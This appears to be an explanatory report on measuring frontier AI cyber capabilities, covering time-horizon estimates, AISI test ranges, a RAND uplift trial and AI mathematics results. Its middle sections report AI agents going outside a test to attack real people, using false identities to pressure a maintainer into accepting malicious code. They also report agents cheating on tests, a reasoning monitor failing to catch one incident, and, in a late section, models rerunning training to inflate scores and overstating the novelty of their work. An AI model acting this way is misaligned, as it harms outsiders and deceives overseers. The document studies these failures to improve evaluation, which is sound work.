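| Time an expert needs | Tasks the model solves |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 89 of 100 |
| 1 hour | 80 of 100 |
| 4 hours | 50 of 100 |
| 16 hours | 20 of 100 |

A curve with *h* = 4 hours and *b* = 1 fits these results, so the model's time horizon is 4 hours at 50% success and 1 hour at 80%. The horizon describes only how the model's success varies with the time people need for tasks like the ones in the set. The model might take ten minutes to finish a task that takes a person 4 hours, and it may not be able to do everything an expert could do in 4 hours.

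AISI uses the 80% level and gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizons of the leading models were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had lowered the estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. Over a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and 94 minutes at the faster one.

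The newer estimate doesn't depend heavily on any single model. Leaving out one model at a time gives doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks, and the LessWrong post estimated about five months for cyber tasks. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either of AISI's trends predicted, and AISI could not tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of faster growth.

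### Do human hours predict what AI finds hard?

There is little direct evidence on how cyber tests built on human attack steps perform. According to the LessWrong post, METR found that the curves fit well, so longer tasks tend to be harder for models. But AISI acknowledges that a good overall fit still allows many exceptions.

Results for GPT-5.5 suggest that a task's difficulty depends on more than its length. The model solved five of AISI's six challenges of eight hours or more on every attempt, and the sixth every time once AISI removed a limit on the number of tokens (pieces of text) the model could process. But it finished The Last Ones, a 20-hour task, in only 3 of 10 attempts, even though AISI allowed up to 40 times the usual token limit on its ranges. The extra hours may explain the difference, or a long chain of connected steps may be harder for a model than a single puzzle of the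 same length.

The times are also uncertain, because most are expert estimates and AISI had only a few timed human attempts at the longest tasks. If experts overestimated the time for every task by a factor of two, every model's horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be correct. If they overestimated only the long tasks, progress would look faster than it was, because recent models' horizons depend mostly on those tasks.

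An unplanned route affects time horizons differently from step counts. Suppose experts need 16 hours for a challenge, and a model finds a shortcut that would take them only one hour if they knew about it. The model gets full credit for a 16-hour task. This may overstate how long the model can work on a task, but it doesn't understate its ability to reach the goal.

The more likely source of underestimation is the choice of tasks. Designers can assign a completion time only to tasks they believe an expert could finish, so the test is unlikely to include goals that people can't reach or don't know how to begin, even if a model might reach them quickly.

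### When models reach the top of the task set

AISI's longest challenge would take an expert 12 hours. Once a model solves nearly everything in the set, the results no longer show where its success begins to fall. If a model solves between 98% and 99% of 12-hour tasks, for example, that result fits both a curve with *h* = 20 hours and *b* = 8 and one with *h* = 1,000 hours and *b* = 1. The model might therefore struggle with a three-day project, or it might manage months of expert work.

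This happened with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI kept their horizons measurable by limiting every model to 2.5 million tokens per task and giving it only simple software. Without the token limit, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. The limit makes models comparable over time, but an attacker would have no reason to observe it, and AISI acknowledges that it understates what the models can do.

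Some danger thresholds lie far beyond the longest challenge. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* reports that Meta's framework includes automatically finding and exploiting flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find. A task set that stops at 12 hours can't show how close a model is to that level. Another Meta threshold is the automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network, but Meta lists expert-level performance on capture-the-flag challenges as the capability that would enable it. When a model reaches the top of those challenges, it is still unclear how close it is to compromising such a network.

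Harder ranges solve this problem only for a while. Two models succeeded in every completed run of Zero Energy, so that range now has the same limitation. Geo News quotes AISI calling the findings "a floor, not a ceiling".

### A weakness in AISI's own systems

Simulated networks can't show how models would deal with a system that people built for ordinary use. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a test on such a system. Over two weeks, AISI staff used several frontier models to look for security mistakes in a copy of the cloud platform its researchers use. The copy had the same defenses as the real platform but none of its users or data.

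The staff assumed that an attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other people's data. They used the models in three ways. In one, a coding agent reviewed the platform's source code. In another, an agent worked alone inside the system. In the third, a security researcher directed the model, approved each action and followed up the best leads by hand.

The code review took the least effort to set up and produced the most reports of serious problems, but many were exaggerated or impossible to exploit. Some described choices the engineers had made deliberately. Experts spent so much time sorting through the reports that the code review became the most labor-intensive of the three methods.

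Both the independent agent and the researcher working with a model found a serious weakness that AISI had not known about. Exploiting it took five steps and would have let an ordinary user access other users' work without those users doing anything. One model found the complete attack for less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers called the path "comprehensible but unintuitive" and thought a routine review would probably have missed it. They have since fixed the weakness.

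This is good evidence that a model can find an unplanned route in a real system. No one had planted the weakness, which came from how the platform had developed. The engineers could follow the route once they saw it, much as the grandmasters could learn some of AlphaZero's ideas from examples.

It doesn't show that the model found something a skilled person couldn't have. AISI didn't ask a human specialist to search the same system with the same time and budget, and routine review is a much lower standard. AISI compares the five-step attack to the skills its ranges assess, so a model that did badly on them might have failed here too. In that case, the planned-route tests would still have been useful.

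A basic commercial alert system flagged none of the agent's activity, but a more advanced monitor detected some of it. An attacker who finds an unfamiliar route may still have to do familiar things, such as repeatedly trying to use someone else's credentials, and defenders can watch for those.

### A trial with 157 participants

AISI also commissioned RAND to find out how much AI helps people who are not expert attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 157 participants, half of whom had access to AI. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026, with models that included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Participants ranged from novices to people with technical training, and they attempted three complete attack chains on practice systems.

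AI made little measurable difference to whether people finished the chains. Most of the estimates were not statistically significant, and almost no one completed the harder chains with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Novices who finished were 2.2 times faster with AI, but this difference wasn't significant either.

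Novices gained most from AI on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them basic skills, motivation or both, which helped them start and keep going. The models also refused some requests from half of the participants with AI access, and 40% of those people had to ask again three or more times. The trial therefore measured the combined effect of the models' abilities, their safeguards and the participants' skill at using them.

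These results don't conflict with AISI's, because RAND tested whether people could do more with help from 2025 models, while AISI tested what later agents could do with little or no human help. In RAND's later experiments with agents, people without cyber expertise could solve all the challenges, which suggests that the trial's results quickly became outdated.

### Which evidence would reveal an unplanned route?

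The uplift trial used attack chains that its designers had chosen and divided into questions, so it could show how far people got along known routes and where AI helped them. It was not designed to find new routes. Even if a chatbot had suggested a better route, a novice might not have recognized it or been able to follow it. But the trial had a comparison group, which AISI's cloud study lacked, so it provides some evidence of how much difference AI made.

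The cloud study could reveal an unplanned route because the agent had a goal and a system that no one had prepared for it, and because engineers examined how it succeeded. Zero Energy had the same advantages in a simulated network. The engineers' examination matters as much as the agent's freedom, since a record of success alone would not have shown whether they already knew the route.

Neither study shows how common such routes are, but together they make it hard to believe that *r*, the chance in the earlier worked example that another route is open, is close to zero for the strongest models. To estimate *r*, evaluators would have to give models and human specialists the same goals on many real systems, then count how often a model that failed the standard tests found a way in. This would be expensive. It would also need careful isolation, because in July 2026 agents in 10 of 122 runs of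 AISI's *Incident Report* challenge acted against real people and organizations on the open internet.

Attackers may not need unusual routes. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September, but that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The agency is concerned that AI makes familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Tests built on known steps can measure that danger well, especially if they also record time and cost. But investigators can only describe attacks that someone has noticed, and organizations are more likely to notice the kinds they already look for.

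## What if a model solves a test by an unplanned route?

The routes that two OpenAI models found on Zero Energy ran through the practice network, so AISI could count them as successes. Other unplanned routes are harder to score. A model may exploit a mistake in the test, or it may leave the test and act against people unconnected to it, as happened at AISI in July 2026.

### The July 2026 incident

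AISI ran seven models 122 times in total to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. In each run, an agent had to find a target, such as a protected piece of data, in a simulated network. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. On July 28, according to AISI's incident report, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and then reviewed the records.

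In 10 of the runs, agents went outside the test and acted against real people and organizations on the open internet. AISI catalogued 19 such actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that these occurred in nine runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with actions outside the test | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
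| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 therefore went outside the test in about 21% of its runs. The count of 17 actions is less useful, because most of them were part of one sustained effort by one agent. That agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, and used false identities to pressure the maintainer (the person who looks after the code) into approving it. A human reviewer caught the code and rejected it. Some later agents found and used material an earlier agent had left behind.

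AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being alert. AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet, so they didn't have to break out of their test environment to do any of this.

According to AISI, the agents were trying to complete their task. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone, or to leave people on the internet alone. AISI hadn't seen a clear need for the latter instruction in models with alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developers intend. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to wrongly believe that it could solve the task only by going beyond its limits. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards this kind of behavior. But faulty prompts can't fully explain it, because agents also went outside the test in some runs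 where they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended.

The attack on the open-source project failed. A score based only on whether the agent found the data would not have revealed the attack, which AISI learned of from the network traffic.

### Replaying the incident

During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as if they were characters in the exercise. AISI and Anthropic both published follow-up investigations of this on October 23. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the model from a point just before the attack, in a simulation with no internet access. In long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The AISI researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection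 to the test.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack was out of scope and would harm someone. When the researchers let it carry on with the task instead, it kept attacking in every sample, even with all 16 additions. Only an explicit instruction not to attack stopped it, and that worked in 22 of 25 samples. Mythos 5 was the worst case, but six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. This result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and behavior was clear in just three models.

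Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it saw that the project was set up for AI coding tools and concluded that an AI must be running it, although many human programmers use such tools. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid reasons, all supporting the conclusion that the target was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that the training process favors finishing the task, though they have only indirect evidence for this cause.

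Some of the original record is hard to explain as a simple mistake. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* quotes the agent as concluding, "This is happening on real GitHub, so the consequences are genuine," while it continued the attack. (GitHub is the website that hosted the project.) Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic itself calling the behavior "a severe form of dishonesty".

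### Shortcuts in other tests

In an earlier assessment, Anthropic describes four incidents in its own testing in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems over seven runs. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it open. Mythos 5 was again the most worrying case. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, partly because the company shared a name with the fictional target. A third model stopped once it realized its target was real, although it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the episode.

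Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The first stage of the search picked out only 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access. In most of the others, the model probably never had a chance to reach a real system, so a rate based on all 481 million would probably understate how often such incidents happen when a model has that chance.

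Smaller violations are much more common. In July 2026, AISI published a study of cheating in its cyber tests. Its definition, which Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026) quotes in full, covers actions that are out of scope or against the rules and that reach the goal by a shortcut the task shouldn't allow. An unplanned route that stays within the rules is therefore not cheating. The Decoder gives the rates for five models:

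| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Nobody had prompted the models to cheat, and AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated. When asked afterwards, the models less than half the time said that what they had done was wrong, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

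Cheating can make a score meaningless. Palisade Research reported in 2025 that some reasoning models tampered with a chess game instead of playing it. Winning that way doesn't show that a model is good at chess. Cheating on a cybersecurity test is harder to interpret, because exploiting a flaw in the test's own software may take some of the skill the test is meant to measure.

### How should evaluators score an unplanned success?

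Suppose a model attempts an invented cyber challenge 100 times. It succeeds by the planned route in 20 runs and by another legitimate route in 15. In 5 more, it gets credit only because of a fault in the test. It fails in the remaining 60. Its score depends on which successes the evaluators count:

| What counts as a success | Score | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| The planned route only | 20% | How often the model succeeds in the way the designers expected |
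| Any legitimate route | 35% | How often the model reaches the goal without help from a fault |
| Anything the scoring program accepts | 40% | How often the model gets credit |

The 20% figure is useful to someone interested in a particular method, such as a defender deciding whether to spend money on blocking it. It's a poor guide to whether the model can reach the goal, since it counts 15 real successes as failures. The 35% figure is the best of the three for that question, because the 40% figure includes successes that depend on a fault a real target probably wouldn't have.

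A release decision could depend on this choice. If the danger threshold were 30%, the model would fall below it under the first rule and cross it under the other two. Evaluators should therefore set both the threshold and what counts as a success before they run the test. Otherwise a developer could look at the results and pick the rule that puts the model below the threshold.

If evaluators drop all 20 unplanned successes and score the rest, 80 runs remain with 20 successes, or 25%. This discards the 15 runs that show a way to the goal the designers had missed, which should lead them to revise the threat model. It also makes this model look the same as one that succeeded 25 times in 100, always by the planned route.

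Dropping only the 5 runs that used the fault is easier to defend. That leaves 35 successes in 95 runs, or about 37%. This assumes that without the fault, those 5 runs would have succeeded about as often as the others. If the model turned to the fault only after everything else had failed, they would probably have been failures, and the true figure is closer to 35%. If it used the fault because that was quicker, it might have succeeded anyway, and the figure could be as high as 40%. Evaluators can find out by repairing the test and running it again, as Glazunov and Brand did with their crash test.

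None of these scores would reveal a problem like the one at AISI. Suppose that in 4 of the 60 failed runs, the agent also tried to attack a company outside the test. The scores would still be 20%, 35% and 40%. If one of those attacks had worked and led the agent to the data, the run would be hard to classify. The agent broke the rules, so the evaluators might discard the run as cheating. But a criminal using the same model wouldn't care about the test's rules, so for an evaluator worried about misuse, the run would be evidence of a real ability.

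It makes more sense to record whether the model reached the goal, how it got there, and whether it stayed within its limits. A run can then count as both evidence of an ability and a violation. This takes more work than reading off a score, and evaluators need to check what the model did rather than rely on its own account. AISI found that models didn't reliably report cheating when asked and often didn't mention it in their reasoning. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident in the company's own tests, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated.

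### Ability and willingness

AISI's incident is better evidence of what Mythos 5 would do than of a new skill. Security specialists already know that attackers deceive people who maintain software, and the agent's attempt to do so failed. It kept trying for a long time without help, which takes some ability. But AISI was surprised because the agent targeted real people when nobody had asked it to.

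Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated scenarios to find out whether other models would do the same. In each, a model was given a cyber challenge with a permitted target and a record of failed attempts. The researchers counted how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge, and examined its reasoning in the other runs to see why it held back.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code outside the challenge | Main reason for holding back otherwise |
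|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, apparently for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack wouldn't work, so it might attack if doing so were easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task, which is good news about its behavior but little evidence of what the model could do for someone who had removed its safety training. These reasons are only indicative, because they come from the models' own reasoning and many runs contained a mixture.

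If one model takes a forbidden route and an equally able model declines it, the second will look weaker on any test that counts every success. An evaluator concerned with misuse would then underestimate the second model's capabilities.

Willingness is also hard to measure in a simulation. The newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement is real. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether better training or awareness of the test explains the better results. Anthropic has some evidence for training, having found in its earlier assessment that adding more alignment exercises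 made a model less likely to reason in a biased way.

GPT-6 Astra's result is the hardest to interpret. In 89% of its runs, the model correctly stated that its tool responses were fabricated. It may have attacked only because it thought nobody could get hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to take such behavior seriously, partly because some models also claim to be in a simulation when they are in real use.

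### Were the tests badly built?

Some critics think we learn more about the tests than about the models from these cases. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, finds it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets, because AISI had turned off the filters and given them open internet access. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure in the recent incidents was a lack of monitoring: "You just don't test without monitoring." In the same article, however, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research calls AISI's experiment "good science and reasonable practice".

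AISI accepts much of the criticism. It is restricting internet access, adding monitors that can block an action as it happens, and checking that each task can be solved by the intended route. CyberScoop describes another case that shows why the last check is needed. AISI accidentally gave a model an impossible task, and the model went to great lengths to cheat.

The critics are right about how the agents were able to reach real people, and right to be wary of the rates, which come from unusual conditions and can't show how often a model would do this in ordinary use. When a fault in a test gives a model credit it hasn't earned, the test overestimates the model's ability, so even many such cases wouldn't show that tests based on human methods miss dangerous abilities.

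But bad design doesn't explain everything the agents did. In July, Anthropic leaned towards this explanation for its own incidents, describing them as closer to operational failures and saying that the models seemed to have believed their targets were simulated. After a fuller investigation, it concluded that the models had been biased towards believing this despite considerable evidence against it, and said it should have avoided such strong claims.

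Comparisons between models support the same conclusion. Anthropic deliberately recreated a faulty challenge that could be solved only by going outside the permitted limits. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. All three faced the same fault, so the difference must come from the models, even if some of it reflects how well each could detect that it was being tested.

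Faulty instructions, impossible tasks and access that somebody forgot to remove are also common in workplaces, where companies increasingly leave agents to work alone. AISI's faulty prompts made some runs invalid as a measure of hacking skill, but those runs still showed what Mythos 5 might do when it believed its task had no permitted solution.

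## How often does AI find methods that experts missed?

To estimate how much risk remains after a failed test, an evaluator needs to estimate *r*, the chance that another route is open. A few striking cases aren't enough, because they don't show how often AI systems looked for a new method and found nothing. Mathematics offers the best counts, because people keep lists of unsolved problems and computers can often check proofs.

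"New" can mean several things, though. An expert would find some AI results easy to anticipate and others almost impossible, and four grades of novelty help to separate them:

| Grade of novelty | What the AI system does | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| A known method pushed further | Applies a technique that specialists already use | Elliptic curves of record rank |
| Known methods combined in a new way | Puts together tools that nobody had combined for this purpose | The attack on the HAWK signature scheme |
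| A new object found by search | Finds an example that people had missed or thought impossible | The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture |
| A new construction | Builds something of a kind the field had not used | The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture |

### Results from familiar methods

An elliptic curve is the graph of an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2. Mathematicians want to know its rational solutions, where *x* and *y* are whole numbers or fractions. One is *x* = 3, *y* = 5. The tangent at that point meets the curve again at *x* = 1.29, *y* = 0.383, which is another solution, and drawing more lines this way gives endless others. A curve's rank is the number of independent starting solutions needed to generate all the rest, apart from a finite number. This curve has rank 1.

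Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record for the rank of an elliptic curve from at least 29 to at least 32. According to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026), the searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. A specialist could have predicted the use of this technique, though perhaps not how much it would raise the record.

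HAWK is harder to classify. It is a digital signature scheme, a way to prove who sent a message, and was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview then found an attack that effectively halves its key strength. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. One researcher, who wasn't an expert in this kind of cryptography, gave the model occasional guidance, mostly on managing the project. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack put no one's data at risk.

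The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (2026), writes that the attack involves no fundamentally new mathematics. In his view, someone just applied well-known tools much more thoroughly. That puts the attack somewhere between pushing a known method further and combining several in a new way.

The comparison between two years and 60 hours is also less dramatic than it looks. Two years is the length of the review, not the time experts spent attacking HAWK, and Green thinks too few people study such schemes for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain. Other candidates in US standards contests have also failed late, including SIKE, which turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop. Still, HAWK had passed the checks experts thought to make, even though it had a serious weakness they could have found with tools they already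 had.

AI can also use known methods where experts don't expect them. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems in mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding one of his favorite tricks in two of the solutions. The trick replaces a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. He was stunned to see it solve two problems that he thought could hardly be further apart.

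A result can be very important without using a very original method. Another of the OpenAI papers concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the zeros that matter have a real part of exactly 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Previously, people had excluded only a sliver of the possible region. One mathematician told Proofs and Prompts that he had considered such a result science fiction. But Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, suggest that its originality may be modest. OpenAI's paper introduces a new technical tool, but it describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

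### New objects and new constructions

The Jacobian conjecture concerns rules that move the points in a space using only addition and multiplication. One such rule moves (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*). Its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the rule stretches or shrinks areas near each point, is 1 everywhere. Moving (*x*, *y*) to (*x* − *y*², *y*) undoes this rule. The conjecture said that whenever the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another rule of this kind can undo the first.

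The Jacobian conjecture had been open since 1939. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample, which shows that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Fortune (2026) reports that mathematicians had verified it by the next morning. They could do this quickly because they only had to calculate the determinant and check that the map sends two different points to the same place, which means it can't be reversed.

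The mathematician Terence Tao observes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that brute force was highly unlikely to find this example. The model must have had some way of narrowing the search, so even this grade can involve insight. OpenAI's May 2026 counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, which is about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, also involved insight. The Decoder reports that a week later, human researchers adapted its core technique to disprove another major conjecture, so the model had found a reusable method as well as an example.

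The clearest candidate for a new construction is the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, also in OpenAI's October release. The conjecture is about networks in which every point needs a color, and every link has a rule that allows only one color at one end once the other end has a color. If some coloring obeys every rule, a computer can find it quickly by trying each color at one point and following the links. The conjecture is that it is NP-hard to tell networks where the best coloring obeys almost every rule from networks where every coloring breaks almost every rule. NP-hard means that a fast general method for this problem would also give fast solutions to a huge class of problems that most experts believe have none.

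In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes messages from his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who has worked towards a proof for many years. She told him that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". A code here is a way of writing information with enough redundancy that a quick test can detect errors. She said it was neither of two codes familiar to specialists, and compared its inventors to aliens.

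Moshkovitz sent these first reactions the night after the release, and she found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help. A computer has checked the proof, which shows that it is correct but not that its ideas are new. She also suspects there may be another proof based on a more natural code. If so, experts might eventually have reached the same result by a route that looked reasonable to them.

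Another proof from the release resembles an unplanned route especially closely. In 1970, mathematicians proved that no algorithm can tell, for every equation built from whole numbers by addition and multiplication, whether it has a whole-number solution. They wanted to know whether the same is true of solutions in fractions. One approach would be to use equations of the same type to pick out the whole numbers among the fractions, so that the 1970 result would carry over. Leech and colleagues explain that the problem stayed open because nobody could do this. OpenAI's model settled the problem without this step, so the step was a bottleneck only on the route people had been taking. The model's proof relies on two other new results from the same release.

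### How many problems has AI solved?

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a post on LessWrong, ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four. The wave includes proofs by AI alone and by people with a lot of AI help. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis itself, working with internal Claude models.

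An older estimate suggests how unusual this is. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found that notable conjectures had a half-life of about 100 years, meaning half were still unresolved after a century. At that rate, about one problem in 300 would be resolved in any six months, and most likely none on a list of 100 would be. AI Impacts warns that biases probably distort its estimate, but they would have to be enormous to explain a jump to 32.

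These figures measure how fast the list is shrinking, not how often a model succeeds when it tries. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and released results on 372, or about 9%. Of those 372, the model fully solved 63%, or about 234, and solved special cases of another 27%. The full solutions amount to 6% of the problems it attempted. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. The typical result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing time, so a 6% success rate is remarkable for problems that had defeated specialists. An earlier OpenAI announcement had given a rate of 45%, which suggests that the rate depends heavily on which problems the company chooses and how much computing it uses.

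The wave doesn't seem to come mainly from AI finding counterexamples, which a fast machine might do by trying many possibilities. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share, 21%, in the OpenAI release. Most of the results were therefore general proofs. But either kind of result may use a familiar method or a new one, so we can infer little about novelty from these shares.

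None of these counts sorts results by how new their methods are, and the number of new methods could be far lower than the number of solved problems. As a hypothetical example, if one in ten of OpenAI's 234 full solutions needed a new construction, that would be about 23 problems, or 0.6% of those the model attempted. If half of the 234 combined known methods in a new way, that would be another 3%.

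The larger figure may matter more to an evaluator, because designers can easily leave a combination of familiar tools off their list of routes.

Even a perfect count would not give us *r*, because open problems differ from the harmful goals in threat models. Experts have failed to solve open problems by every method they tried, whereas people already know ways to reach many of those goals, so another route to a harmful goal might be easier to find than a proof. But a mathematical problem has a precise statement and a clear test of success, which real attacks often lack.

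### Do AI research ideas hold up?

Evidence from other sciences is less impressive. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) invited the scientists behind 121,640 preprints, mostly in biology and medicine, to rate hypotheses that AI models had generated from the puzzles in the scientists' own papers. Of the 6,749 who took part, 5,259 gave usable ratings. Each rated up to five hypotheses, drawn from a pool of 26 models, for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and whether they would want to pursue them.

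The models rarely proposed that an expected effect would be absent. Human authors did so in only 0.8% of papers, but every model did so much less often. In 90.6% of the cases where an author had proposed such a hypothesis, none of the models did. This could be a weakness in a search for unplanned routes, because finding one may depend on noticing that an assumed obstacle doesn't exist.

Bao and colleagues also found that models that answer without reasoning at length tended to converge on similar hypotheses. Models that reason first did not, and the diversity of their hypotheses did not differ significantly from that of human authors. The study therefore doesn't show that current models produce less varied hypotheses than people do.

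The study by Bao and colleagues gives a good reason to distrust AI judgments of novelty. Two models rated hypotheses on a nine-point scale, and both scored the AI-generated ones as more novel than the authors' own, by 7.30 to 6.20 in one case and 6.67 to 4.36 in the other. The experts' ratings did not support that preference. An evaluation that used a model to count new ideas could easily count too many.

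Human judges can also be too generous. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarizes two studies by Si and colleagues of ideas for AI research, generated in 2024. Experts who didn't know where the ideas came from rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ones (5.64 vs. 4.84). In the second study, 43 researchers each spent about 100 hours carrying out one randomly assigned idea, and other experts reviewed the results.

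| Change in rating after someone carried out the idea | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before testing, AI ideas scored higher than human ideas on expected effectiveness, 6.00 to 4.83. After testing, they scored lower, 4.13 to 4.78, though that difference wasn't statistically significant. The researchers had changed only experimental details, so the drop didn't come from rewriting good ideas. The models were much weaker than today's. Even so, a study like Bao's, which only collects ratings, can't show which AI ideas would have worked.

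Another approach compares AI ideas with the papers people wrote next. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) estimated the likely impact of each idea from citations to similar papers. AI ideas scored 21% lower on average than human follow-up papers. Mathematics was the only one of 12 fields without a significant difference, which fits the recent wave of proofs. But this estimate of impact is crude, since its predictions for human papers had a correlation of only 0.155 with their citations.

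### Can AI invent a training method?

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more direct test from Epoch AI of whether a model could match a real human innovation it had never seen. The innovation was a recent training method in which an AI system teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had to invent a method that would beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) and no internet access.

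Sol achieved 15% of the gain from the human method, and Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. Sol's figure rises to 35% without adjusting for how much its method slowed training, but the adjusted comparison is fairer. Even Sol's small gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. The test scored improvement and didn't require the human solution, so a model with a completely different method could have done well.

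Both models made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would sometimes produce a good score. Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Their write-ups also made borrowed or useless techniques sound new.

Newer models were probably trained on the human paper but still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra came closest, with a partial version of the published method. Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce the method but stopped after several bad results. Even when the models had the right idea, they struggled to carry it out.

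In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the papers' authors rejected both results.

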